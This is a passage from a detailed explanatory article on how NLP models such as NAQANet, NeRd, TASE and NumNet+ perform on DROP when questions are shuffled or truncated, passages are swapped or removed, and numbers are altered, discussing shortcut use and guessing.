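Here q is the probability that the reordering model assigns to the original sentence, given the scrambled words, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to it without any hint. The higher the score, the easier it is to work out the word order from the words alone. RoBERTa tended to keep its answer on a scrambled sentence when this score was high. The estimate of this effect is shaky, because its uncertainty interval runs from −0.09 to 3.67 and so just includes zero effect. The strength of the pattern also varied widely between tests. It was almost absent when RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative, and strong for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, which is the closest of these tests to DROP.

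If numset behaves like BoolQ, many of the scrambled questions that models answered correctly still had a recoverable meaning. The result would then be much weaker evidence against the models.

### How well people cope

The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether 61.09 is high or low for a person trying their best. Research on other tests suggests that people find scrambled text hard, but those results don't apply directly to DROP.

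Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, gave two experts 200 pairs of scrambled sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One expert got 58.1% right and the other 37.8%, where random guessing would get about 33%. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had picked scrambled pairs that it got right, so its score can't fairly be compared with the experts' scores.

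Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, asked crowd workers whether sentences made sense. The workers rejected 94.2% of shuffled sentences as incomprehensible, compared with 7.8% of normal ones. But they saw each sentence on its own and only had to accept or reject it. A DROP reader also has the passage, which might state one population of 10000 and another of 1100. That reader could reasonably call the jumbled population question meaningless and then use the passage to answer it correctly.

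*Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022) tested models on damaged versions of several datasets. It avoided the problem by leaving DROP's paragraphs in their original order, on the grounds that reordering them "will also confuse humans".

### The same effect in other tests

Models had coped with shuffled words before DROP, when Pham and colleagues tried their method on GLUE, a collection of short language tests on which several models had overtaken humans. They took sentences that a model had classified correctly and shuffled the individual words. In five of six yes-or-no tests, between 75% and 90% of the answers stayed correct. In the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about 51%, or chance level. So the models could use word order when the task was directly about it.

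Pham and colleagues measured sensitivity to word order as

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b),

where p is the percentage of answers that stay right and b is the percentage that chance would give. A value of 0 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 1 means that it reduces a model to guessing. The grammar test came out at 0.99. A test of whether one text implies another came out at 0.49, and a test of whether a paragraph answers a question at 0.21.

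Taking p from the last column of the table and setting b to 2% puts the DROP models on roughly the same scale. NeRd scores (100 − 77) / 98, or about 0.23, and TASE scores about 0.58. By this measure, NeRd was about as insensitive to word order as the models were in the least sensitive of the six GLUE tests.

Gupta and colleagues found much the same in five tests of inference, paraphrase and sentiment. RoBERTa gave its original answer to between 79% and 88% of shuffled examples, with high confidence. They argued that a shuffled sentence has no correct answer, so a reliable model should choose at random and with low confidence. They said a model that does neither is using the wrong information. This argument holds only if shuffling destroys a sentence's meaning, which the work on recoverable sentences disputes.

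Swapping just two nouns is a sharper test because it keeps the question grammatical but changes its meaning. Pham and colleagues turned a question about smoking marijuana and lung cancer into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the models kept 87% of their correct answers after such swaps. Only half of the original pairs were duplicates, and most of those should have stopped being duplicates after the swap, so a careful reader would have changed far more answers. A reader might take the marijuana example for a slip of the tongue, but keeping the same answer after a noun swap is harder to excuse than keeping it after a random jumble.

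*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) objected to a related claim by other researchers, who had pretrained RoBERTa on shuffled text and found that it scored only 3.3 points below the normal version on GLUE. The paper showed that this model had still learned a good deal about normal word order. A simple classifier using the model's internal vectors could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for the normal model and 50% to 53% for one with no information about position.

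They also tried harder tests, and on most of these the gap grew to an average of 8.1 points. In one, the model must work out who "he" is in a sentence about Sid explaining a theory to Mark and failing to convince him, which depends on who did the explaining. Two of the tests with the largest gaps had been filtered to remove examples with easy cues, which suggests that a model's insensitivity to word order depends a lot on the test. If a dataset contains cues that work without word order, as DROP does, training on it does little to make a model learn to use the order.

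A later experiment on DROP itself supports this. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, retrained NAQANet and two sizes of MTMSN on equal numbers of scrambled and normal examples, with "invalid" added as a possible answer. The retrained models labeled between 94.6% and 99.9% of scrambled questions invalid, depending on the model and the size of the blocks. They mislabeled at most 3.15% of normal questions as invalid and largely kept their normal scores.

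An inability to detect word order therefore does not explain why the original models ignored it. They had never seen a scrambled question in training and had no way of declining to answer one. But detecting a scrambled question is a different skill from using word order to understand a normal one, so a retrained model could flag every scrambled question and still answer normal ones exactly as before.

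### Large language models and scrambled text

With newer models, researchers can better test whether a right answer to a garbled question can come from understanding it, by asking the model to write out the original. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside each word, so that "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno". GPT-4, released that year, restored the sentences almost perfectly, cutting the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to get back to the original) by more than 95%.

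GPT-4 could also solve mathematical word problems in this form. Its accuracy was 66.9% with normal questions and 64.2% after Cao and colleagues scrambled the letters within every word. The older GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. This test differs from the DROP shuffle because the digits stayed intact and the words stayed in order. Still, it shows that a model can answer a garbled question by working out the original, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

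Shuffling words does more harm when their order determines the answer. In *Word Order's Impacts*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on questions such as whether Richard Nixon was born before John F. Kennedy, where swapping the names reverses the answer. Scrambling lowered the model's score by 35% on these questions, but by only 0.1% on multiple-choice questions about computer science. The DROP results are not broken down by whether word order matters.

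Some models can answer questions using scrambled text that they usually cannot unscramble. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) gave LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 science questions, each with two facts that together led to the answer. Shuffling the words of the facts hardly affected accuracy. But when asked to restore the original word order, LLaMA 2 succeeded on only 10% of the facts and Flan-T5 on 21%, mostly short ones. The researchers concluded that the models were not internally unscrambling the text before answering.

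That conclusion may be too strong, since a reader can get the gist of a jumble without recovering the exact wording, and a scrambled sentence often has more than one valid order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve large language models on scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. No model restored more than 32% of them when answering directly, although DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 62% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly while getting the order wrong, so failing to restore a sentence doesn't show that a model has missed its meaning.

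*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the reasoning instead of the question. It gave three recent models written solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with all the words in random order, and the models still answered 62% to 90% of the problems correctly. This is probably easier than reading a scrambled question, because a written solution is likely to contain the answer.

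A large drop doesn't show that a model reads well, either. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) rearranges the words of school mathematics problems in Hindi without changing their meaning, which is possible because Hindi word order is fairly free. With one style of prompt, accuracy still fell by between 3 and 33 points, depending on the model. TASE's steep fall on shuffled DROP questions could mean that it had learned to follow word order, or just that unfamiliar input disrupted it more than it disrupted NeRd.

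### Cutting the question short

In their other test of the questions, Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept only the first two, three or five words. The population question became "How many?", "How many years?" or "How many years did it?". The average question in numset has 12 words, so these cuts remove most of the content, and no model could recover it. These are the F1 scores.

| Model | Two words | Three words | Five words | Full question |
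|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 6.25 | 6.93 | 7.98 | 10.77 |
| NAQANet | 3.84 | 11.42 | 19.51 | 45.65 |
| MTMSN | 6.11 | 11.99 | 22.83 | 78.01 |
| NeRd | 8.68 | 15.42 | 25.72 | 79.02 |
| GenBERT | 6.03 | 11.48 | 19.23 | 73.25 |
| TASE | 8.64 | 12.20 | 23.87 | 79.22 |
| NumNet+ | 4.32 | 11.70 | 22.45 | 79.80 |

Questions cut to two words gave the models almost no information. The bag-of-words model scored 6.25, higher than four of the six specialised models. NeRd answered 17.75% of questions exactly right when the correct answer was one of the ten most common, but only 4.2% otherwise. It was evidently falling back on answers that had often been right in training.

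A third word helps a lot because it usually shows what to count. After "How many years?", a model can look for dates in the passage and subtract one from another. If there are three dates, there are only three possible pairs, so a random choice will often be right. As NeRd was given more of the question, it also depended less on common answers, and its scores on common and rare answers moved closer together, to 21.5% and 11.9% with three words and 30.81% and 22.23% with five.

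The five-word results are harder to interpret because some questions are short. "How many touchdowns did Brady" is nearly all of a question about how many touchdowns Brady threw, so a model can answer it without guessing. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also say that most models kept a third of their correct answers with five words, which slightly overstates the results. Judged by F1, NAQANet kept 43%, NeRd just under 33% and the other four between 26% and 30%.

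### Which test is better evidence of guessing

A model that is guessing should score lower on passages that contain more numbers, because it has more wrong answers to choose from. Al-Negheimish and colleagues give three models' F1 scores on both tests, broken down by how many numbers the passage contains.

| Model and question | Up to 12 numbers | 13–18 | 19–23 | More than 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
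| MTMSN, shuffled single words | 50.05 | 47.14 | 54.88 | 48.29 |
| NeRd, shuffled single words | 60.05 | 61.37 | 64.76 | 58.00 |
| TASE, shuffled single words | 34.91 | 34.17 | 38.98 | 29.26 |
| MTMSN, first five words | 30.28 | 24.76 | 18.27 | 16.72 |
| NeRd, first five words | 32.79 | 28.11 | 21.57 | 19.01 |
| TASE, first five words | 29.11 | 25.92 | 21.95 | 17.35 |

With only five words of the question, each model's score fell by 40% or more between the passages with the fewest numbers and those with the most. With shuffled questions there was no steady fall, and MTMSN and NeRd did nearly as well on the passages with the most numbers as on those with the fewest. Passages with many numbers may come with different kinds of questions, which could explain part of the fall but can't easily explain why scores fell so much only with the shortened questions, since the shuffled versions were made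 from the same questions.

The shortened questions are therefore better evidence of guessing than the shuffled ones, because they leave out information that any reader would need and the models' scores on them are consistent with guessing. The shuffled questions mainly show that the models made limited use of word order. The models seem to have answered these correctly largely by matching the question's words to the right part of the passage, which requires less than full understanding but is still quite different from guessing.

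The five strongest models also scored only 11 to 16 points by guessing from three-word questions, about 15% to 20% of their scores on full questions. A model trained on three-word questions might do better, so these scores are not an upper limit on what guessing can achieve. They also don't show that the models guessed when they had the whole question. The models had to give some answer to the three-word questions, and a person would also have guessed.

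## Questions asked with the wrong passage or none

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also tested the models on the original questions without the passages. A model that bases its answers on the text should then get almost every question wrong. Most of the six DROP-specific models did lose most of their correct answers, but NAQANet kept nearly all of its correct answers on comparison questions.

### Three replacements for the passage

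In the first condition, each question in numset came with a passage picked at random from the same set. In the second, every question came with the text "This is a sentence," because the models could not run on an empty passage. In the third, every question came with one fixed passage from DROP's hidden test set, which was the same kind of text as the training passages but unrelated to the questions. These are the F1 scores on numset.

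| Model | Right passage | Random passage | Dummy text | Fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 10.77 | 6.32 | 7.19 | 5.05 |
| NAQANet | 45.65 | 16.92 | 14.28 | 15.91 |
| MTMSN | 78.01 | 10.95 | Did not run | 9.56 |
| NeRd | 79.02 | 14.39 | 13.44 | 12.83 |
| GenBERT | 73.25 | 11.64 | 7.77 | 8.92 |
| TASE | 79.22 | 16.36 | 15.49 | 15.60 |
| NumNet+ | 79.80 | 9.44 | 9.36 | 10.51 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues write that the models scored between 10% and 17%. But their figures for the six models range from 7.77 to 16.92, and five of the 17 results are below 10.

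When given a random passage, the five strongest models lost between 79% and 88% of their F1, so on numset as a whole they depended heavily on the text. NAQANet lost 63%.

Sensible guessing would achieve some of the remaining score. Guessing at random between the two options on comparison questions would score about 7 points, and giving DROP's most common answer to every other question would add perhaps 3 or 4. The total of about 11 is close to what MTMSN, GenBERT and NumNet+ scored with a random passage. NeRd, TASE and NAQANet scored 3 to 6 points higher.

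### Where the surviving answers came from

Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that most of the answers that stayed correct were spans rather than numbers, which suggested that these answers came mainly from comparison questions. They therefore took the comparison questions that each model had answered correctly with the right passage and calculated the share kept, meaning the percentage still correct after the change.

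| Model | Correct with right passage (of 998) | Kept with random passage | Kept with dummy text | Kept with fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.80% | 95.43% | 94.96% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72.03% | 72.43% | 71.64% |
| TASE | 829 | 63.09% | 59.83% | 55.61% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.71% | 24.93% | 36.85% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56.18% | Did not run | 58.24% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.18% | 16.48% | 27.51% |

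For NAQANet, 97.80% of the 635 comparison questions is 621, which is worth 9.1 points of exact match on numset's 6,848 questions. NAQANet's exact match with a random passage was 15.92, so comparison questions supplied at least 57% of that score, although they make up only 15% of numset.

The same calculation gives 62% for MTMSN, 58% for NeRd, 52% for GenBERT and 50% for TASE. Only NumNet+ is much lower, at 31%. These are minimum figures, because a model may also have got the right answer by chance to a comparison question it had originally got wrong.

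The models did far worse on the 5,850 questions with number answers. With a random passage, no model got more than 9% of them right, even if all the other answers that stayed correct belonged to this group. A model could get much of that score by guessing common answers such as 2, without doing any arithmetic on the passage.

### What a coin toss would keep

The study gives no chance level for the share kept, which makes the percentages easy to misread. Suppose a model correctly answers 700 comparison questions that each name two candidates. If the passages are then removed and the model picks between the candidates at random, it will still get about 350 right. Its share kept will be about 50%, even though it is using no evidence.

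MTMSN's 56.18% and GenBERT's 56.71% with a random passage are therefore close to what guessing would produce. They are a little too high for a fair coin, since with 700 questions luck alone would rarely move the result more than 4 points from 50%. But a guesser doesn't have to be fair. Let p be the probability that a model picks the first-named candidate when it guesses, and let r be the proportion of its originally correct answers that were named first. Then

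share kept = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

If p is 0.5, the share kept is 50% whatever r is. If 60% of the correct answers are named first and the model picks the first candidate 80% of the time, the share kept is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. A mild preference for the first candidate would be enough to explain MTMSN's result.

The 50% level applies only to questions that name both candidates. A question such as "Which team scored more points in the second half?" may name neither, and a model without the right passage would have almost no chance of guessing the team. NAQANet's result with the dummy text shows that such questions can't be very common. The dummy text, "This is a sentence.", contains no teams or population groups, so a correct answer could only have come from the question. NAQANet still answered 606 of the 998 questions correctly, so at least that many contain their own answer.

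The number of possible answers makes a similar difference in tests of large language models. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) gave four open models questions from several reading tests without the passages. The models got 2% to 6% right on the first version of SQuAD, where the answer can be any stretch of the passage, and 36% to 61% on BoolQ, where the answer is yes or no. The higher BoolQ scores don't necessarily mean it is a worse test, since they are scattered around the 50% expected from random guessing.

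### Answers that the question gives away

A model can do better than a coin flip if the question alone makes one candidate more likely. Anyone who knows what a household is can tell that a town has more people than households, and other comparisons are nearly as predictable. Ran and colleagues give the example of a question about which age group is larger, "under the age of 18" or "18 and 24". The first group spans 18 years and the second only seven, so the first is the better guess for most towns. In the town the passage describes, however, 10.1% of residents were under 18 and 56.2% were between 18 and 24. NAQANet+, Ran and colleagues' improved version of NAQANet, answered "under the age of 18". It gave the same answer when they changed "larger" to "smaller", so it had evidently not compared the two percentages.

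Ran and colleagues noticed another clue in the order of the candidates. The answer to many of DROP's comparison questions is the candidate named first. They traced this to the crowd workers, who often made a new question by changing only the wrong candidate. A worker who had asked whether a census counted more Germans or English might next ask about Germans or Irish. "Germans" is the right answer to both questions and comes first in both, so a model can learn to prefer the word, its position or both.

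To counter this, Ran and colleagues added copies of such questions to the training data with the candidates swapped, so that "English or Germans" appeared as well as "Germans or English". They also had crowd workers rewrite the comparison questions in the development set, swapping candidates where possible. NAQANet+ answered 69.11% of these rewritten questions exactly right after training with the swapped copies and 65.28% without them. The clue evidently affected what the model learned, but the model can't have relied on it alone, because a model that always chose the first candidate would get about half of the swapped pairs right.

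The original NAQANet, trained without the swapped copies, got 64% of the comparison questions right with the correct passage and at least 62% with a random one. Cues in the questions therefore raised its accuracy at least 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why NumNet+ fell below half

NumNet+ kept only 22.18% of its correct answers when given a random passage, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the graph the model uses in its decision, which links the numbers in the passage by size. A random passage would put the wrong numbers in the graph and so lead to a wrong decision.

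That could explain why NumNet+ lost its ability to choose between the candidates, but a model guessing between two candidates should still be right half the time. To fall to 22%, NumNet+ must either pick the wrong candidate more often than the right one or give answers that are neither candidate. GenBERT, which has no graph, also fell well below half with the dummy text and the fixed passage.

A possible explanation is that NumNet+ copied its answers from the passage. Like NAQANet, the original NumNet first predicts the type of answer. When an answer appeared in both the question and the passage, Ran and colleagues trained the model only to copy it from the passage. This rule helped with ordinary questions, and removing it from NAQANet+ lowered its score on the rewritten comparison questions by 5 points. But a model trained this way will fail if the passage doesn't mention the candidate answers.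 Given a question about Germans and Irish and a passage about a football game, it might answer with the name of a quarterback.

Suppose NumNet+ copied something irrelevant for a fraction f of the questions and chose at random between two answers for the rest. It would keep (1 − f)/2 of its correct answers, so a share of 22.18% would mean f is about 56%. The same calculation gives an f of 67% with the dummy text and 45% with the fixed passage.

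This explanation is conjecture. According to its code page, Ran and colleagues built NumNet+ on NumNet, but Al-Negheimish and colleagues do not report which type of answer NumNet+ chose after they replaced the passages. If most of the wrong answers were candidates named in the question, the explanation would be wrong.

GenBERT's results fit the same idea. It kept 56.71% with random passages but only 24.93% with the dummy text ("This is a sentence."). Al-Negheimish and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities between passages in the development set. A model that copies from the passage can't find a candidate answer in the dummy text, but a random passage about another town's census may well mention Germans and Irish and so provide one.

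### Other tests with part of the input missing

Researchers call this kind of experiment a partial-input test. Kaushik and Lipton ran it on five reading comprehension datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). They trained models on data in which either the questions or the passages were random, then compared them with models trained on the full data.

Several of the tests needed surprisingly little reading. In bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with computer-written stories, models that weren't given the right question still got more than half the answers right on 14 tasks. In a test based on children's books, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and then fills in a missing word. When the word was a verb, a model that wasn't shown the story got 55.7% right, compared with 52.5% for one that was.

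SQuAD questions were much harder to answer without the passage. QANet's F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0, or 5% of the full score. On DROP, as an earlier section described, the same kind of model kept about a quarter of its much lower score. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a reading test should report such results, along with how much of the passage a model needs.

Kaushik and Lipton trained a new model on incomplete examples, which measures how well answers can be predicted without the missing part. Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead took the six DROP models, already trained on complete examples, and changed the passage only during testing. This reveals more about the models themselves.

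Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, argue that how the passage is removed also matters. A model that has always been given a passage may behave strangely without one just because the input is unfamiliar. They prefer to swap in a passage from another example, which at least looks normal, and count how often the answer changes. The random-passage condition on DROP is this kind of swap, while the dummy text is closer to deletion.

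They ran the test on models for ten datasets. Between 97.6% and 99.5% of answers changed after the swap on SQuAD 2.0, even though a model trained on only the questions did very well on that dataset. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, only 47% to 82% changed. So models can mostly ignore strong clues in the dataset they were trained on, and a researcher can't tell which models use the clues just by finding them in the data.

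When the original passage was replaced with a random one, NAQANet changed 2.2% of its correct answers to comparison questions, and NumNet+ changed 77.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for SQuAD 2.0, where models can reply that the passage has no answer. The DROP models didn't have that option, and even a careful reader given a random passage and forced to choose between two candidates would change only about half of the answers.

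Elazar and colleagues also warn that a swap works only if the new passage is unrelated. They left out SNLI, a dataset written from image captions, because many captions describe similar people and scenes. In a sample of 50 swapped pairs, the expected answer was correct for only 70%. DROP has a similar weakness, since a question about people and households may be paired with another town's census. A model that bases its answer on the wrong census will still correctly answer "people". The dummy text rules this out, and NAQANet and NeRd kept about as many answers with it as with random passages.

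Models released since then still do well on some tests with part of the input missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without providing the images. On six widely used tests, the models' scores without the images were on average 70% to 80% of their scores with them. This ratio resembles the share kept, but it compares average scores instead of tracking individual questions. It also includes lucky guesses. A model that scored 80% with the images on a four-option test and guessed blindly without them would still have a ratio of 31%.

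Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray test with the images removed, to find out how much the questions alone reveal about the answers. The model beat the leading models on new questions from the same test, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with DROP, the wording and structure of the questions contained information that their writers had not meant to provide.

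### When a right answer means that the passage went unused

A model that can answer without the passage may still use the passage when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this with a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways when part of each example is hidden, but may learn to do the task properly from complete examples.

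Srikanth and Rudinger tested this with RoBERTa on SNLI and a related dataset. A version of RoBERTa trained on only one of the two sentences in SNLI got 70% right, so the data contained strong clues. The researchers then picked examples that a simple model or a model with partial input had answered correctly, and edited the rest of the text by hand so that the right answer changed. A model that relied on the clues would have kept its old answer and been wrong. RoBERTa trained on complete examples got at least 75% right for seven of the eight kinds of edit and 42% for the eighth, so it had mostly learned to use the whole text despite the clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) likewise notes that success with partial input shows that a clue exists but not that models use it.

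NeRd's result on DROP fits both readings. It kept about 72% of its correct comparison answers in all three conditions. It may have answered 44% of the questions without using the passage and guessed at random between two options on the other 56% when the right passage was missing, which would give 72% (44 + 56/2). Or it may have used the passage for every question when it had the right one, and otherwise relied on clues in the question that led to the correct answer 72% of the time.

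Al-Negheimish and colleagues write that NAQANet and NeRd keep almost all their predictions and don't seem to take the text into account. For NeRd this is too strong. It lost 212 of its 758 correct answers when given a random passage, so the right passage had made a difference to at least those. The share it kept hardly changed from one wrong passage to another, as one would expect from a model that relies on the question whenever the passage doesn't help.

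The conclusion is much safer for NAQANet, which lost only 14 of its 635 correct answers when the passage was removed. If it had been comparing figures in the passage, some of its correct answers should have differed from the most plausible guess, as a reader's would for the town full of 18- to 24-year-olds. Those answers would have become wrong without the passage, so there were at most 14 of them. NAQANet also got 363 comparison questions wrong even with the right passage. The simplest explanation is that it relied on clues in the question with or without the passage, and was right when those clues pointed to the right candidate. Other researchers have said that NAQANet compares numbers well, a claim the next section examines.

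A lower share kept means that a model's correct answers depend more on the passage, which is generally better on a reading test. NAQANet has the highest share and the lowest accuracy on comparison questions, at 64%. NumNet+ has the lowest share and the second-highest accuracy, at 81%, behind TASE at 83%.

Individual answers are a better guide than average scores to whether a model uses the passage. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of language models on epidemiology questions, found that two models did no better with the full document than without it on one part of the test. The likely reason is that, given a long text, they tended to select too many options, which exact match counts as a failure, and not that they ignored the document. Their answers probably changed even though their scores stayed level.

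Models can also answer correctly without the full input and without relying on a crude shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave 12 reasoning models the options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. Their written reasoning showed some of them recalling facts and eliminating options, as a person might. Answering "people" when the census passage is missing is equally reasonable, unless the model would give the same answer when the passage supported a different one.

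### What a wrong answer leaves open

The low scores on number questions don't prove that the models used the passage properly for those questions. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) explain why in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They built a version of SNLI in which code words in the two sentences gave away the answer, but only in combination. If the first sentence contained A, then B in the second meant that the second followed from the first, F meant that it contradicted the first, and D meant neither. A model given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

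They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although a person could infer almost nothing about whether a boy is crying from a single noun such as "camera". The extra word let the model solve 15% of the examples that had seemed to require both sentences.

The same thing could happen with DROP's census questions. A model that always subtracts the second census figure from the first will fail with a random passage, just as a model that understood both figures would. Replacing the passage can show that a model needs the text, but finding out what it does with the numbers requires changing them and keeping the rest of the passage.

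## Passages with changed numbers

Changing only the numbers in a passage shows whether a model's method works for other numbers. Wallace, Wang and colleagues tried this on NAQANet in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), after concluding that the model was surprisingly good with numbers. Kim, Hong and colleagues tested stronger models in *Have You Seen That Number?* (2021) and concluded that they could not extrapolate to numbers outside the range common in training.

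### NAQANet's scores on comparisons and superlatives

Wallace and colleagues pointed out that NAQANet can do much of DROP's arithmetic without knowing how large any number is. If one Super Bowl took place in 1997 and another in 2003, the surrounding words are enough to show which year to subtract. Counting doesn't require this knowledge either. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked at comparison questions and superlative questions, which ask for the longest, shortest or largest of something.

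| Question type | Questions | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All development questions | 9,536 | 46.2 | 49.2 |
| Comparison, either-or | 477 | 86.0 | 89.0 |
| Comparison, other | 227 | 47.6 | 49.8 |
| Superlative, all | 861 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| Superlative with a number as answer | 475 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Superlative with a span as answer | 380 | 59.7 | 66.3 |

Either-or questions name both candidate answers, as in "Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay?" NAQANet scored 89.0 F1 on these, 40 points above its average and within 7 points of the human score on the whole test. Wallace and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned to compare numbers while learning to read, from only questions and answers.

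The either-or score is much weaker evidence than it looks, because NAQANet keeps almost all its correct comparison answers without the right passage. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used a different and broader set of 998 comparison questions, so the two results aren't exactly comparable. NAQANet got about 410 of the 477 either-or questions exactly right, and it lost only 14 correct answers across all 998 questions when given a random passage. If the 998 include all 477 either-or questions and both studies marked them the same way, NAQANet would still get at least 396 of the 477 (83%) right with a random passage, and the right passage would add at most 3 points.

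The superlative scores don't have this problem. One passage lists field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards, and a question asks for the length of the longest. Nothing in the question suggests 53, so the model has to get it from the passage. A model that found the four field goals and then guessed among them would still be right a quarter of the time, and more often in games with fewer field goals, so some of the 68.8% may be luck.

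### A stress test inside the model

Changing a number in a passage can change the answer to a question about it. To avoid this, Wallace and colleagues changed only the vectors that NAQANet receives for the numbers and left the text as it was. For example, if they added 50 to each of the field goals above, the network would receive the vectors for 83, 71, 103 and 74. It would still answer by pointing to a position in the text, so if it pointed to the third field goal, its answer would be 53 and would count as correct.

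Researchers either added the same random whole number to every number in a passage or multiplied every number by it. In two further tests, they replaced digits with words, such as "seventy-five" for 75.

| Change to the numbers | F1, all questions | F1, superlatives | Change in superlative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 | – |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 | −3.6 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 | −27.3 |
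| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 | −28.4 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 | −35.7 |
| Write 0 to 20 as words | 45.5 | 63.8 | −3.9 |
| Write 21 to 100 as words | 41.9 | 46.1 | −21.6 |

The method doesn't keep every answer correct. For example, a question might ask which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards. If the passage's numbers go up by 50 and the 20 in the question stays the same, every touchdown qualifies. Superlative questions seldom contain a number, so results on them are more reliable than the overall results.

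Under the largest multiplication, superlative questions lost more than half of their F1, while the others lost about a sixth. Superlatives make up 9% of the questions, and the averages imply that F1 on the other 91% fell from about 47.4 to 39.5.

These losses support part of what Wallace and colleagues claimed. Adding the same amount to every number, or multiplying every number by the same amount, doesn't change which field goal is longest. A model that ignored the numbers and always chose the last field goal in the passage would therefore give the same answers as before. NAQANet's answers changed a great deal, so it must have been using the numbers.

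One way to find a maximum is to give each number a score that rises with its size and choose the number with the highest score. This method compares numbers correctly wherever the scores rise. But training does not force the scores to keep rising beyond the range of numbers in the training data. If 103 and 83 get about the same score, the model cannot identify the larger one, even though it can compare 53 and 33.

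Wallace and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a small network to pick the largest of five numbers from the vectors NAQANet uses to represent them. With numbers from 0 to 99, the network was right 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they trained it on numbers from 0 to 150, its accuracy was 31% on numbers from 151 to 160 and 25% on numbers from 151 to 200.

Vectors from an untrained network that reads numbers character by character gave 97% on the same task, so the 91% doesn't show that NAQANet itself had learned the sizes of numbers. A number's size is evidently easy to recover from the way it is written, whether or not a model has learned to use it.

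A small network trained on NAQANet's vectors for the words "zero" to "ninety-nine" picked the largest of five numbers 97% of the time, so the vectors contained information about the numbers' size. Yet NAQANet lost 21.6 points on superlative questions when Wallace and colleagues wrote the numbers from 21 to 100 as words. DROP passages usually give such numbers in digits, so the words rarely appeared in NAQANet's training data.

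### Adding and multiplying in the text itself

Kim and colleagues changed numbers in DROP's development passages. They used software to label each number by type and changed only quantities, plain counts and sums of money. They did not change dates, times, percentages or ordinals such as "third", since multiplying the year 1926 by 100, for example, would make a biography nonsensical. For each changed passage, they also changed the numbers in the question and the reference answer.

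These are the F1 scores after adding 10 or 100 to the numbers, or multiplying them by 10 or 100.

| Model | Original | Add 10 | Add 100 | Times 10 | Times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 49.24 | 43.61 | 40.34 | 34.09 | 26.01 |
| NumNet | 68.31 | 61.12 | 60.75 | 43.84 | 31.68 |
| NumNet+ | 84.42 | 66.19 | 66.05 | 66.01 | 58.80 |
| GenBERT | 72.30 | 63.80 | 59.72 | 47.58 | 45.10 |

NumNet+'s F1 of 66.01 on passages with numbers multiplied by 10 may be a misprint. It is more than 10 points above the EM of 55.44, while the two scores are within 4 points of each other in the model's other results.

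Some of the changed passages are absurd. In an example from a poster for *Have You Seen That Number?*, a 45-yard field goal by a kicker named Kasay becomes a 4,500-yard one. A football fan could still say which of two such kicks was longer.

Kim and colleagues blamed the numbers in DROP's training passages. These include counts as high as 48 million, but the median count is 31 and the median quantity is 27, so a model trains on few large numbers. They also blamed the way BERT-style software splits uncommon words and numbers into pieces. On the poster, 21260 becomes "212" and "60", while 21262 becomes "212", "6" and "2", so the model receives two nearly equal numbers in quite different forms.

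NumNet lost more than half of its F1 even though it has a graph that links the numbers in a passage by size. Multiplying the lengths of a set of field goals by 100 doesn't change which is longer, so the links between them stay the same. But NumNet must also use the numbers' vectors to find the relevant numbers and choose an answer, and the graph evidently didn't make up for unfamiliar vectors.

### Checking the reference answers

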